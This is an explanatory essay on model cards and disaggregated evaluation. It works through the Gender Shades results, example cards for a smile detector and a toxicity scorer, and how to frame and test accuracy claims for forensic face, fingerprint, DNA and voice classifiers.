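# Model Cards as a Template for Testing Forensic and Other High-Stakes Classifiers

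## What a model card is and what it reports

A model card is a structured document in which the developer of a trained model states what the model is for, how it was tested, how well it performed and what its limits are. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a card of one or two pages. Eight of the nine authors were at Google and the ninth was at the University of Toronto. They presented the proposal at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Atlanta in January 2019.

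Here, a model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output. Many models are classifiers, which assign each input to a category, such as labeling a photograph "smiling" or "not smiling." A model card has nine parts, which include who makes the model, what it is for, and when not to use it. The test results are the unusual part, because Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report them separately for each group of people and each set of conditions that might change how well the model works.

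### The problem and the precedents

By 2018 organisations were using trained models in health care, employment, education and law enforcement, but there was no standard for what developers had to tell them about those models. The existing documentation gave little information about how well a model performed or what it was intended for. As a result, faults were found only after they had affected people. In the best-known example cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

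The model card proposal borrows from older industries that had already faced this problem. Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, however simple, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) had just adapted that practice to the data from which models learn. It explains that real capacitors depart in various ways from the idealised equation for them, and that a departure harmless in one circuit can ruin another. A buyer therefore needs measurements taken under stated conditions to tell whether a capacitor will work in a given circuit. Model cards apply the same reasoning to the finished model.

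Two other precedents concern people whom testers had left out. Car-safety laboratories began using crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after research on real side-impact crashes showed that serious head injuries were more common among women than among men. Drug companies ran trials only on men, and women who later took the drugs received overdoses. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration responded to the wider problem in 1998 by requiring trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

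### Breaking results down by group

This practice is called disaggregated evaluation. The tester reports results separately for each group or condition instead of giving only one overall figure. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) show why this is needed with a simple example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. Suppose a test set holds 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and the tool gets every A right and every B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, which does not reveal that the tool is useless for group B.

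Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time may still not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues retell a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others sued General Motors in 1976 for discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were male factory workers. The counts by sex and by race both looked acceptable even though Black women had no chance of a job. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for *intersectional* results, meaning results for groups defined by two or more characteristics.

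The same pattern turned up in software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped the faces as lighter or darker using the Fitzpatrick scale, dermatologists' six-step classification of skin type. Each product misclassified the following percentages of faces:

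| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product looks fairly good if judged by its overall figure. Its error rate was 10.7 per cent for women as a whole, but 1.7 per cent for lighter-skinned women and 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women, so women did not all share a moderate problem. Only the last four rows of the table show where the errors fall. None of the three companies had given performance figures on existing benchmarks in its documentation. Microsoft wrote only that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise".

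Poor picture quality might have caused some of the errors, since the photographs from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more variation in pose. To check, the two researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. *Gender Shades* reports that darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates in this subset, between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent, compared with at most 1.6 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The result does not isolate skin colour as the cause, however, because skin colour could be correlated with facial geometry or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory for this reason, because a tester who wants conclusive evidence has to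 account for every other factor that could affect performance, which is hard.

### Scores, thresholds and four error rates

Most classifiers compute a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of an email filter that scores each message between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that it is spam. The operator picks a decision threshold, and the filter moves every message above it into a spam folder. Raising the threshold puts fewer genuine messages in the folder but lets more spam reach the inbox, and lowering it does the opposite.

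The spam score is meant to be a probability, so 0.75 means a 75 per cent chance. Many scores look like probabilities but are not. Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates how toxic a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised these scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a mixture unlike any real forum. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that seven in ten such comments are toxic. Some services show users no score. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label "male" or "female", using a fixed threshold that customers could neither see nor change.

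With the threshold in place, every test item lands in one of four boxes, according to what is true of it and what the tool reported. The table of the four counts is a *confusion matrix*. Here is one with invented numbers, for a smile detector and 1,000 photographs:

| | Person is smiling | Person is not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a smile | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Tool reports no smile | 20 | 760 | 780 |
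| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool is right 940 times, an accuracy of 94 per cent. It makes 40 errors of one kind (false positives) and 20 of the other (false negatives), and each can serve as the top of two different fractions:

- False positive rate: of the 800 people who are not smiling, the tool reports a smile for 40. 40/800 = 5 per cent.
- False negative rate: of the 200 people who are smiling, the tool misses 20. 20/200 = 10 per cent.
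- False discovery rate: of the 220 smiles that the tool reports, 40 are wrong. 40/220 = 18.2 per cent.
- False omission rate: of the 780 photographs in which the tool reports no smile, 20 contain one. 20/780 = 2.6 per cent.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse, but in this example one is more than three times the other. The false positive rate is the share of people not smiling whom the tool reports as smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of the tool's positive reports that are wrong, so it is the relevant figure for someone deciding how far to trust a positive report.

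The false discovery rate also depends on how common smiles are. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 people were smiling, and the tool still had a false positive rate of 5 per cent and a false negative rate of 10 per cent. It would then report 90 real smiles and 45 false ones, so the false discovery rate would rise to 33 per cent.

Which of the four error rates matters most to people depends on their role. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, the operators of a surveillance system may want a low false negative rate, so that it misses few people, while the people under surveillance may want a low false positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all four rates on the card and explaining which the developer prioritized and why.

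### The nine parts of the card

The first part, *model details*, covers who developed the model and when, which version it is, and how that version differs from the last one. It also lists the type of model, the training algorithms and any fairness constraints, a paper or other source of further information, how to cite the model, the licence, and an address for questions. A reader can infer a possible conflict of interest from the developer's name, and can match a known bug to the version that has it. Developers may withhold proprietary training techniques.

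In the second section, *Intended use*, the developer lists the primary uses, the primary users and the uses that are out of scope. The developer can define a use broadly or narrowly. For example, a plant identifier might cover the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope entry on warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is roughly a word or part of one.

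The third part, *factors*, is where the card becomes a plan for testing. A factor is anything that may change performance, and there are three sorts:

- Groups are sets of people, or of other test items, that share one or more characteristics.
- Instrumentation covers the equipment that captured the input. For a photograph that includes the lens, the image stabilisation, the shutter speed and even the background blur that a phone adds in portrait mode.
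- Environment covers the surroundings. Face detection tends to be less accurate in poor light, for example, or when the air is humid.

Under the card's *relevant factors* prompt, the developer lists the factors that could foreseeably affect performance and explains how it identified them. Under *evaluation factors*, the developer lists those that the test actually covered. If the lists differ, the developer should explain why. For instance, a developer might know that skin type matters for face detection but have no test images labelled by skin type. Comparing the two lists is probably the most useful thing a sceptical reader can do with the card, because it shows which relevant factors were not tested.

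Labeling test data by group requires someone to decide which race or gender to record for each item, and it is not always clear that a dataset should include such labels at all. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves or, failing that, clearly marking the labels as an observer's perception. They also advise developers to consult privacy and legal experts about which groups they may responsibly infer.

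The fourth part, *Metrics*, has three prompts. In response to the first, the developer states which performance measures the card reports and why it chose them over others. For the second, the developer gives the decision threshold and the reason for it; on a digital card, a slider should ideally let the reader try other thresholds and see how the error rates change. For the third, the developer explains how it estimated the uncertainty in the figures, for example with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the test data at a stated level, usually 95 per cent. Uncertainty matters more when the results are broken down by group, because each group contains fewer test items than the whole. For tools whose main output is a score, a card can also compare the distribution of scores across groups, using statistics such as means and quartiles.

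*Evaluation data* is the fifth part. The developer names the test datasets, explains why they were suitable, and describes any preprocessing. The data should include typical cases and foreseeable difficult ones. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a model for a workplace where everyone is demographically alike. A test set that mirrors the staff would be representative but would make the model look better than it is, so they suggest a second set with children, elderly people and others from outside the usual workforce. They prefer public datasets, which let outsiders repeat the test.

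Preprocessing can change a test's result, so developers should disclose steps such as dropping images without faces. If software selects the images, the test set keeps only the faces that the software found. Barocas and colleagues point out that such a test of a face identification system cannot uncover unequal performance in the detection step. If the software missed one group's faces more often, the results would exclude those failures.

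The sixth part, *training data*, should ideally be as detailed as the part on evaluation data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that ownership or a confidentiality agreement may prevent this, and in that case they ask for basic facts about how the groups are distributed in the data.

The results come seventh, under *quantitative analyses*. The two prompts in this section are for unitary results (performance for each factor separately) and intersectional results (performance for combinations of factors), with confidence intervals where possible. Readers will look for gaps between groups, and several formal definitions of fairness each require that a particular gap be absent. If all groups have the same false negative rate, the tool satisfies "equality of opportunity"; if they also have the same false positive rate, it satisfies "equality of odds".

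A gap between groups is weaker evidence of unfairness than those definitions suggest. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that results by group are critical for assessing fairness, but that equal performance is an unreliable measure of it. Suppose a tool estimates the risk of a disease as accurately as the data allow in two groups, one of which is in worse health. A larger share of the healthy people in that group will have risk factors and score above the threshold, so the group will have a higher false positive rate. This gap reflects a real difference in health, and forcing the rates to be equal could make the predictions worse. Conversely, if the test data are a biased selection from the population, the results may look fine but fail to hold outside the test. The paper therefore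 recommends that evaluators state their assumptions about how the data arose and add analyses that control for differences between the groups. Results by group on a model card give the reader something to investigate, but they do not settle whether the tool is fair.

The eighth part, *ethical considerations*, has five prompts: whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it informs decisions about matters such as health or safety, what the developer did to reduce risks, what harms could result and for whom, and which known uses are especially fraught. A developer who cannot determine the likelihood or size of a harm should record that they considered it but that it remains unknown. The ninth part, *caveats and recommendations*, covers remaining concerns: further tests needed in light of the results, relevant groups missing from the evaluation data, advice on use, and a description of the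 ideal test set.

### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how the format works. The first describes a classifier that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018 to detect smiles in photographs. They took a neural network trained to recognise faces and trained it further to distinguish smiling faces from non-smiling ones. Its intended uses include finding pictures of smiling people in a collection and describing photographs to blind people. Detecting emotions is out of scope, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged only the shape of the face.

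The training and test pictures came from separate portions of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity faces. The evaluation factors were gender and age, which third-party annotators had labeled from appearance as male or female and young or old. For each group and each combination of groups, the card gives all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5. The stated reason for this threshold is that all four rates then fall in the same range, from 0.04 to 0.14, but that has no connection to what any user of the tool would need.

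The 95 per cent confidence intervals come from *bootstrap resampling*. The tester draws test pictures at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. The tester then recalculates the error rates and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, so many of those the tool reported as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning that the tool missed a larger share of their real smiles. As in the invented example above, a false discovery rate also rises when smiles are rare in a group, and older male celebrities may smile less for the camera. Either way, a reported smile on an older man deserves less trust. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may not suit a diverse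 audience and may be most useful where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, as in an application that collects "fun moments". The second recommendation is a little at odds with the result for older men, since such an application relies on positive reports, which were often wrong for them.

The card discloses what the test left out. It lists age, gender, race, Fitzpatrick skin type, camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, but reports results only for age and gender because no public dataset of smiling faces had labels for the others. The caveats repeat that the evaluation does not capture race or skin type, cite earlier findings of unequal errors, and describe an ideal test set that would add skin type, camera and environment. They also note that two gender categories are too few. A careful reader who wants to use the detector on a poorly lit picture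 of a dark-skinned person can quickly see that the card contains no evidence for that use.

The paper also mistakenly swaps two denominators in its explanation of the metrics, giving the false discovery rate as a fraction of negative predictions and the false omission rate as a fraction of positive ones.

### The toxicity scorer

The second card covers the toxicity model of Perspective API. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other forums, which paid raters had marked as toxic or not. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. The card recommends using the model to support human moderators and to give people feedback as they write. It rules out fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals.

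The relevant groups here are those a comment mentions, and the factors are words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "Black". They were tested because early models had given high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man", as Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw found in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of comments overall, and the models had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

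Real comments make a poor test of this fault, since they contain the same imbalance. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote harmless templates ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all ___") and put each identity term into each template, which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because every term appears in the same sentences, any difference in scores between terms is due to the terms themselves. The sentences are less realistic than real comments, and they cover only a small set of very specific comments, a limit listed in the card's caveats. Mitchell and colleagues used a version of this test set that also combines identity terms.

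Their metric, *pinned AUC*, needs no threshold. It builds on the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1.00, and random guessing gives 0.50. Calculating the AUC separately for each identity term would miss inflated scores for one group. Suppose a tool inflates the score of every comment containing the word "short", toxic or harmless. It still ranks the toxic ones higher among those comments, so their AUC stays high, but a harmless remark about short people may outscore real abuse of someone else. Pinned AUC addresses this by mixing comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and calculating the AUC of the mixture. In Dixon and colleagues' illustration, three groups each have an AUC of 0.93, but pinned AUC is 0.79 for the group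 with inflated scores and 0.84 for the other two.

On the card, version 1 of the toxicity model performs poorly for several terms, above all "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 does much better on them. The card presents these results as a chart. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, give numbers from the earlier Jigsaw test set for version 1 and for version 6, the release after the one on the card:

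| Identity term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In between, Jigsaw had applied techniques to reduce bias. The main technique in its published experiments was adding harmless text containing the affected terms to the training data, so that those terms no longer appeared mostly in abuse.

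The same paper found a weakness in the metric. When Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless sentences containing the word "gay" from the test set, version 1's pinned AUC for that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, even though the model had not changed. Pinned AUC averages over pairs of toxic and harmless comments. The model's bias shows up when a harmless sentence about gay people is paired with a toxic one about somebody else, and the deletion removed many of those pairs. The comparison on the card is still valid because the template sentences are evenly balanced. Real comments rarely are, so a developer who applied the card's metric to them could understate or exaggerate a bias.

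Mitchell and colleagues instead concluded from the two versions that a model can change drastically from one release to the next, so each release needs a new card. Perspective's later history supports this. Jigsaw published model cards, but according to Hartmann and colleagues it also retrained the model silently, with no change log and no way for users to keep a fixed version. They cite a rescoring of one widely used set of prompts in which a later version labelled a net 49 per cent fewer prompts toxic. A card for one version is little help to someone who cannot find out which version produced a score. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service closes on 31 December 2026.

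### Criminal justice and the author's integrity

Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind uses with higher stakes than smile detection or comment filtering. They describe the framework as suitable for analysing systems that public institutions use in important decisions, such as criminal risk assessment, which estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, and criminal DNA analysis. Both examples come from the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), a report on legal challenges to government use of such systems, which devotes a session to each. Mitchell and colleagues include no card for either.

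*Model Cards for Model Reporting* warns that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", a warning that applies especially to forensic and other high-stakes classifiers. The developer chooses the factors, test data, metrics and threshold, and then reports the outcome. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental, and they also wanted third-party audits and adversarial testing. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) noted that developers often omit details such as results by group, the part that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most.

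## Stating the claim and choosing the conditions to test

A vendor may describe a face-search tool as "99 per cent accurate". Nobody can test that claim as it stands, because the vendor has not said what the tool got right 99 per cent of the time. The figure could be the share of searches that found the right person, the share of reported matches that were correct, or the share of all comparisons that came out right, and a tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

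The figure also depends on the photographs. GAO's *Forensic Technology* (2021), an assessment of police fingerprint, face and DNA software by the US Congress's audit office, draws on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST searched a database of 1.6 million people using algorithms from two vendors that supply federal agencies. The algorithms failed to rank the right person first in 0.1 to 0.66 per cent of searches when the *probe image* (the picture submitted for the search) was a custody photograph, and in 0.88 to 3.17 per cent when it was a webcam picture. Both vendors could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy for custody photographs, but at least one could not for webcam pictures.

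### The seven parts of a testable claim

An evaluator can fix the claim by specifying seven parts: the tool and its version, the task, the user, the population, the input conditions, the threshold, and a measure with a bound. A model card has prompts for most of these, but not for the bound, which is the level of performance that would count as success. Without a bound, a developer can call the tool validated whatever the result. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "fit for purpose", which means little until someone has stated the purpose and what counts as fit. They want laboratories to define the purpose before validation begins.

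The claim should name the software version because products from one vendor can differ widely in accuracy. In NIST's tests, four face-recognition algorithms from a single vendor had miss rates between 0.10 and 2.09 per cent on custody photographs. Vendors submit their software to NIST as a sealed package without version details, so GAO could not confirm that police forces were using the versions NIST had tested.

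The task has to be narrow enough to have a right answer. PCAST (2017), the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gives the example of a shoeprint. An examiner might conclude that a size 12 running shoe of a certain model left the print, or that one particular shoe did. PCAST treats these as different methods, and evidence for the first does not support the second.

Users matter because they prepare the input and interpret the output. Before a fingerprint search, an analyst often marks the *minutiae*, the points where a ridge ends or forks. NIST found that accuracy improved by 12 to 15 per cent when analysts could see the matching print while marking. They could never do this in a real search, but the improvement shows roughly how much accuracy depends on the marking. Some users of face search alter the probe image, for instance by rotating the head to face forward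 or pasting open eyes over closed ones.

For a search tool, the population includes the people in the database as well as the people being sought. When NIST enlarged its database from 1.6 million to 12 million custody photographs, the miss rate for the same two vendors rose from 0.1–0.66 per cent to 0.13–1.17 per cent. Many police searches return a list of fixed length, and that length serves as the threshold. In NIST's test, the FBI's face-search algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.88 per cent of searches, but left that person out of the top 50 in only 0.28 per cent. FBI officials told GAO that they typically return up to 50 candidates, while a state laboratory said it might get five candidates.

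A claim that gives a percentage should state what its numerator and denominator count, because even a measure that sounds precise can be ambiguous. In describing a 2018 FBI study of fingerprint searches, GAO puts the share of searches that ranked the right print first at 63.3 to 69.6 per cent in one passage and at 90.2 to 91.8 per cent in another. The second range may count only the searches that ended in an identification, but GAO does not explain the difference.

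Here is the "99 per cent" claim rewritten for an invented tool, with invented figures:

| Part | What the vendor left open | Entry in the testable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Which release, with which settings? | Tool X, version 4.2, default settings |
| Task | Finding, confirming or ruling out a person? | Search 2 million custody photographs with one face image and list up to 20 candidates |
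| User | Who runs it and what may they change? | Trained analysts in the force's imaging unit, who may crop the image but not retouch it |
| Population | Whose faces? | Adults of any sex or ethnicity whom the force might seek or hold on file |
| Input conditions | What kind of picture? | Stills from street and shop cameras, day or night, with at least 60 pixels between the eyes and the head turned by no more than 30 degrees |
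| Threshold | How similar must a candidate be? | A score of 0.80 or higher |
| Measure with a bound | 99 per cent of what? | If the person is in the database, the list includes them in at least 90 per cent of searches. If not, the tool returns any candidate in at most 5 per cent. Both bounds apply separately to day and night footage |

The evaluator now knows which results would refute the claim. Suppose the test includes 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, and the right person appears on 930 of the lists. The overall rate of 93 per cent seems to clear the bound, but the claim fails if 200 of the stills came from night footage and the tool succeeded on only 150 of them. Its rate would then be 97.5 per cent by day and 75 per cent by night.

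The vendor may reasonably respond by excluding night footage from the claim. The evaluator should then test the narrower claim on new images, because a claim limited to the conditions where the classifier did well in one test will always look good on that test.

### How the use decides the test

A tool that suggests leads, one that supports an examiner and one that replaces the examiner need different evidence, even if the software is identical.

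When a tool suggests leads, it returns a list of candidates, and a person decides whether any of them are worth pursuing. The police agencies that GAO interviewed test such tools by counting how often the right person appears at or above each position on the list. They do not count false positives, because a list of 50 candidates will contain at least 49 wrong ones. The agencies rely on the analyst to remove the wrong candidates, and NIST notes that it does not test the analyst's decision.

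If the person sought is not in the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong, and the harm depends on whether the analyst rejects them all. A test of a lead-generating tool should therefore include such searches and have analysts review the candidate lists as they would at work. Testers cannot assume that the analysts' judgement is independent of the software. GAO cites a 2020 experiment in which an earlier decision by a computer or another person influenced people's judgements of whether two faces matched.

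A useful test of a tool that supports examiners compares examiners who have the tool with examiners who don't. Researchers at NIST and the University of Maryland made roughly this comparison for pairs of faces. According to GAO, the true positive rate was about 93 per cent for face experts, above 95 per cent for the best algorithm, and close to 100 per cent for an expert combined with that algorithm. Two experts together reached about 98 per cent. A laboratory that already has a second examiner check each result should therefore compare the software with that arrangement, over which the gain is only about two percentage points. GAO quotes no false positive rates for these pairings, so the figures do not show whether the software also prevented wrong matches.

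A tool that replaces the examiner has nobody to catch its mistakes, so its own error rates must be acceptable for every kind of material it accepts. It also needs a tested way of rejecting the rest.

Swofford and Champod divide this range into six levels, a scheme modelled on the car industry's levels of automated driving:

| Level | Name | Role of the algorithm | Basis of the reported conclusion |
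|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No algorithm | None in evaluating the evidence | Expert's opinion |
| 1 | Algorithm assistance | Optional check after the expert has formed an opinion | Expert's opinion |
| 2 | Algorithm quality control | Compulsory check after the expert has formed an opinion | Expert's opinion, supported by the algorithm |
| 3 | Algorithm-informed evaluation | Compulsory, before the expert forms an opinion | Algorithm's output, supported by the expert |
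| 4 | Algorithm-dominated evaluation | Evaluates the evidence while the expert checks that it suits the material | Algorithm's output |
| 5 | Algorithm only | Evaluates the evidence with no human oversight | Algorithm's output |

The biggest change for the evaluator comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the examiner reaches an opinion before seeing the output, so the evaluator has two separate answers to compare with the truth. The informative cases are those where the two answers differ. At Level 1 the examiner may ignore the algorithm, and Swofford and Champod call this the level's main limitation, since nothing stops an expert from wrongly dismissing a correct output. A test at Level 1 should record how often that happens. At Level 2 the laboratory's written procedure settles disagreements, so the procedure needs testing too. From Level 3 on, the output shapes the opinion, and the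 evaluator can measure its effect only by giving comparable cases to examiners with and without it.

Swofford and Champod place fingerprint database searches at Level 0 because their scale covers only the evaluation of evidence, not the search for candidates. By the same logic, a face search that picks 20 people out of 2 million would count as "no algorithm", although it determines which people the examiner looks at. A buyer could wrongly conclude from a Level 0 rating that a search tool doesn't need testing.

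For fingerprints, Swofford and Champod recommend starting with a short pilot at Level 1 and then aiming for Level 2 or 3. The Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *What FSSP Leaders Should Know About Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the heads of US crime laboratories, also expects most forensic uses of AI to settle at Levels 1 to 3. But its Level 3 makes the algorithm optional, while Swofford and Champod's makes it compulsory. Because the level number alone is ambiguous, a claim should describe the tool's role in words.

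### PCAST's two kinds of validity

A method can be sound in general and still go wrong in a particular case. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review of methods for matching evidence such as DNA, fingerprints and bitemarks to a source, separates a method's general soundness from its reliability in a particular case.

*Foundational validity* means that a method can, in principle, be reliable. More than one research group must have tested it under conditions appropriate to its intended use. Their studies must show that the method is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, with error rates low enough for that use.

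*Validity as applied* means that the examiner has used the method reliably in practice. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can apply it reliably, and must have done so in the case at hand. In testimony, they must not claim more than the evidence supports. PCAST asks experts to report the method's false positive rate and sensitivity (the share of true matches it finds), and to show that the samples in the studies are relevant to the facts of the case.

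DNA analysis illustrates both. For a sample from one person, PCAST found that each step had strong empirical support, so the method has foundational validity. But if a laboratory swaps or contaminates samples, the result is not valid as applied. For complex mixtures, PCAST found that studies had established the validity of some computer programs only for three contributors, with the smallest contributing at least 20 per cent of the intact DNA. A laboratory that ran such a program on a five-person mixture in 2016 was outside the tested range, even if it worked carefully. The FBI and others have since published further studies, including one with data from 31 laboratories.

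PCAST later said that a study establishes a method's validity only within the bounds set by its test problems. The "input conditions" entry in the seven-part claim should therefore match those bounds.

The right test of foundational validity depends on how much judgement the method involves. If a procedure leaves little or no judgement to the examiner, researchers can measure the accuracy of each step. If it relies on judgement, PCAST calls for *black-box studies*, in which many examiners each decide many cases whose answers the researchers know. Software at Levels 1 to 3 still leaves room for judgement, so a study of the software alone would not be enough. The laboratory must also show that published results hold for its own staff, equipment and procedures, a smaller exercise that Swofford and Champod call *verification*.

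PCAST applied these standards only to evidence in court and accepted that investigators may use exploratory methods. A tool that suggests leads can therefore be useful without meeting the standards, but its vendor cannot cite success in investigations as proof that the tool is fit for use in court.

Many practitioners rejected PCAST's insistence on testing. Forensic organisations argued that research on how features vary, together with examiners' experience, training and professional standards, could establish a method's validity without black-box studies. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared the field to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when they have no trial evidence. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. It added that none of its critics had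 identified another way to validate a method that depends on judgement. I think this reply answers the argument from experience, because an examiner who never learns the true answer in casework cannot discover a steady rate of error.

The U.S. Department of Justice raised a better objection in January 2021. It argued that there is no single scientific way to validate a method, that PCAST had wrongly treated nine criteria for study design as inseparable, and that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. The point about the criteria is partly reasonable, since a study that misses one of them may still be informative. The point about error rates is correct, but it is an argument against quoting one overall figure, not against measuring error rates. Evaluators should measure them separately for different laboratories and kinds of case, as disaggregated evaluation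 does.

### Factors in forensic material

After settling the claim and the use, the evaluator has to choose which conditions to vary. The three kinds of factor on a model card (groups, instrumentation and environment) all have forensic counterparts, but much of the variation in casework comes from the state of the trace.

For a *fingermark*, the print that someone leaves at a scene, the main problems are area and distortion. The mark may come from a small part of the finger, or the finger may have slipped and smeared it. A smaller area usually contains fewer minutiae, so the number of minutiae is a workable stand-in for area. The following figures, which GAO took from NIST's 2012 test of five algorithms, are the approximate percentages of searches that put the right print first:

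| Factor | Easier condition | Result | Harder condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, as graded by analysts | "Excellent" | 88–100 | "Bad" | 40–78 |
| Number of minutiae | 46–106 | 90–100 | 6–10 | 10–40 |
| Rotation from upright | 10–19 degrees | 44–78 | 90–180 degrees | 0–48 |

The FBI considers these results out of date and told GAO that its current system accepts prints at any angle. However, the quality of the mark affected accuracy in the FBI's own 2018 study, where the right print appeared among the top 20 candidates for 94.4 per cent of marks graded "good" and 32.8 per cent of those graded "ugly". These grades are subjective, so a claim that specifies a minimum number of minutiae is easier for another laboratory to check.

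For DNA, the factors include the quantity and condition of the sample, the number of contributors, each person's share of the DNA, and whether the contributors are related. The software reports a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the DNA profile is if the person of interest contributed than if an unknown, unrelated person did. In a study that the FBI helped conduct, cutting the DNA from 1 nanogram to about 0.03 nanograms reduced the ratio for a true contributor by a factor of more than 50 trillion. Degrading the DNA reduced it by a factor of about 10 million, and adding a third person to a two-person mixture reduced it by a factor of 1,000.

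A sound program should report weaker evidence from poorer material, which contains less information, so these drops are not errors. The dangerous error is a high ratio for someone who contributed nothing. GAO reports that in the data from 31 laboratories, 20 of 28.25 million tests on known non-contributors gave ratios above 10,000, and the highest was 505,924. An evaluator should therefore include non-contributors at every quantity and every number of contributors. The analyst sometimes has to tell the program how many people contributed, so the evaluator should also test what happens when that number is wrong.

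Face images vary in resolution, lighting, pose and face coverings. Only a minority of the algorithms that NIST tested could match a profile view to a frontal photograph. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 60 combinations of camera and algorithm on people with and without masks. The median system identified 93 per cent of people without masks and 77 per cent of those with masks. Most failures came from the camera system, not the algorithm's comparison of images, so a test that started with photographs already taken would have missed them.

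Error rates also vary between groups of people. NIST found that false positives were two to five times more common for women than for men, although the gaps were small in the best algorithms. Database size, which affects face searches as described above, does not fit neatly under any of Mitchell and colleagues' three headings, so a forensic card needs an extra line for it.

GAO's *Forensic Technology* (2020) also covers voice recognition. The recording channel matters for a voice much as the camera does for a face. A telephone line, for example, removes some of the frequencies that a microphone in an interview room would capture. The length of usable speech matters much as the area of a fingermark does, because a few words give the software less to compare than several minutes of conversation. An evaluator should vary the channel and the length of speech, and should include pairs of recordings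 from different channels if casework will involve comparing an intercepted call with a police interview.

### From relevant factors to evaluation factors

An evaluator can draw up the list of *relevant factors* by combining earlier test results with a survey of the laboratory's own cases. For example, they might record the resolution, pose and lighting of the last 500 probe images that a police force submitted. The survey also helps in choosing which values of each factor to test. If half the faces have fewer than 40 pixels between the eyes, a test that starts at 60 pixels is a poor guide to how well the classifier works on the force's images.

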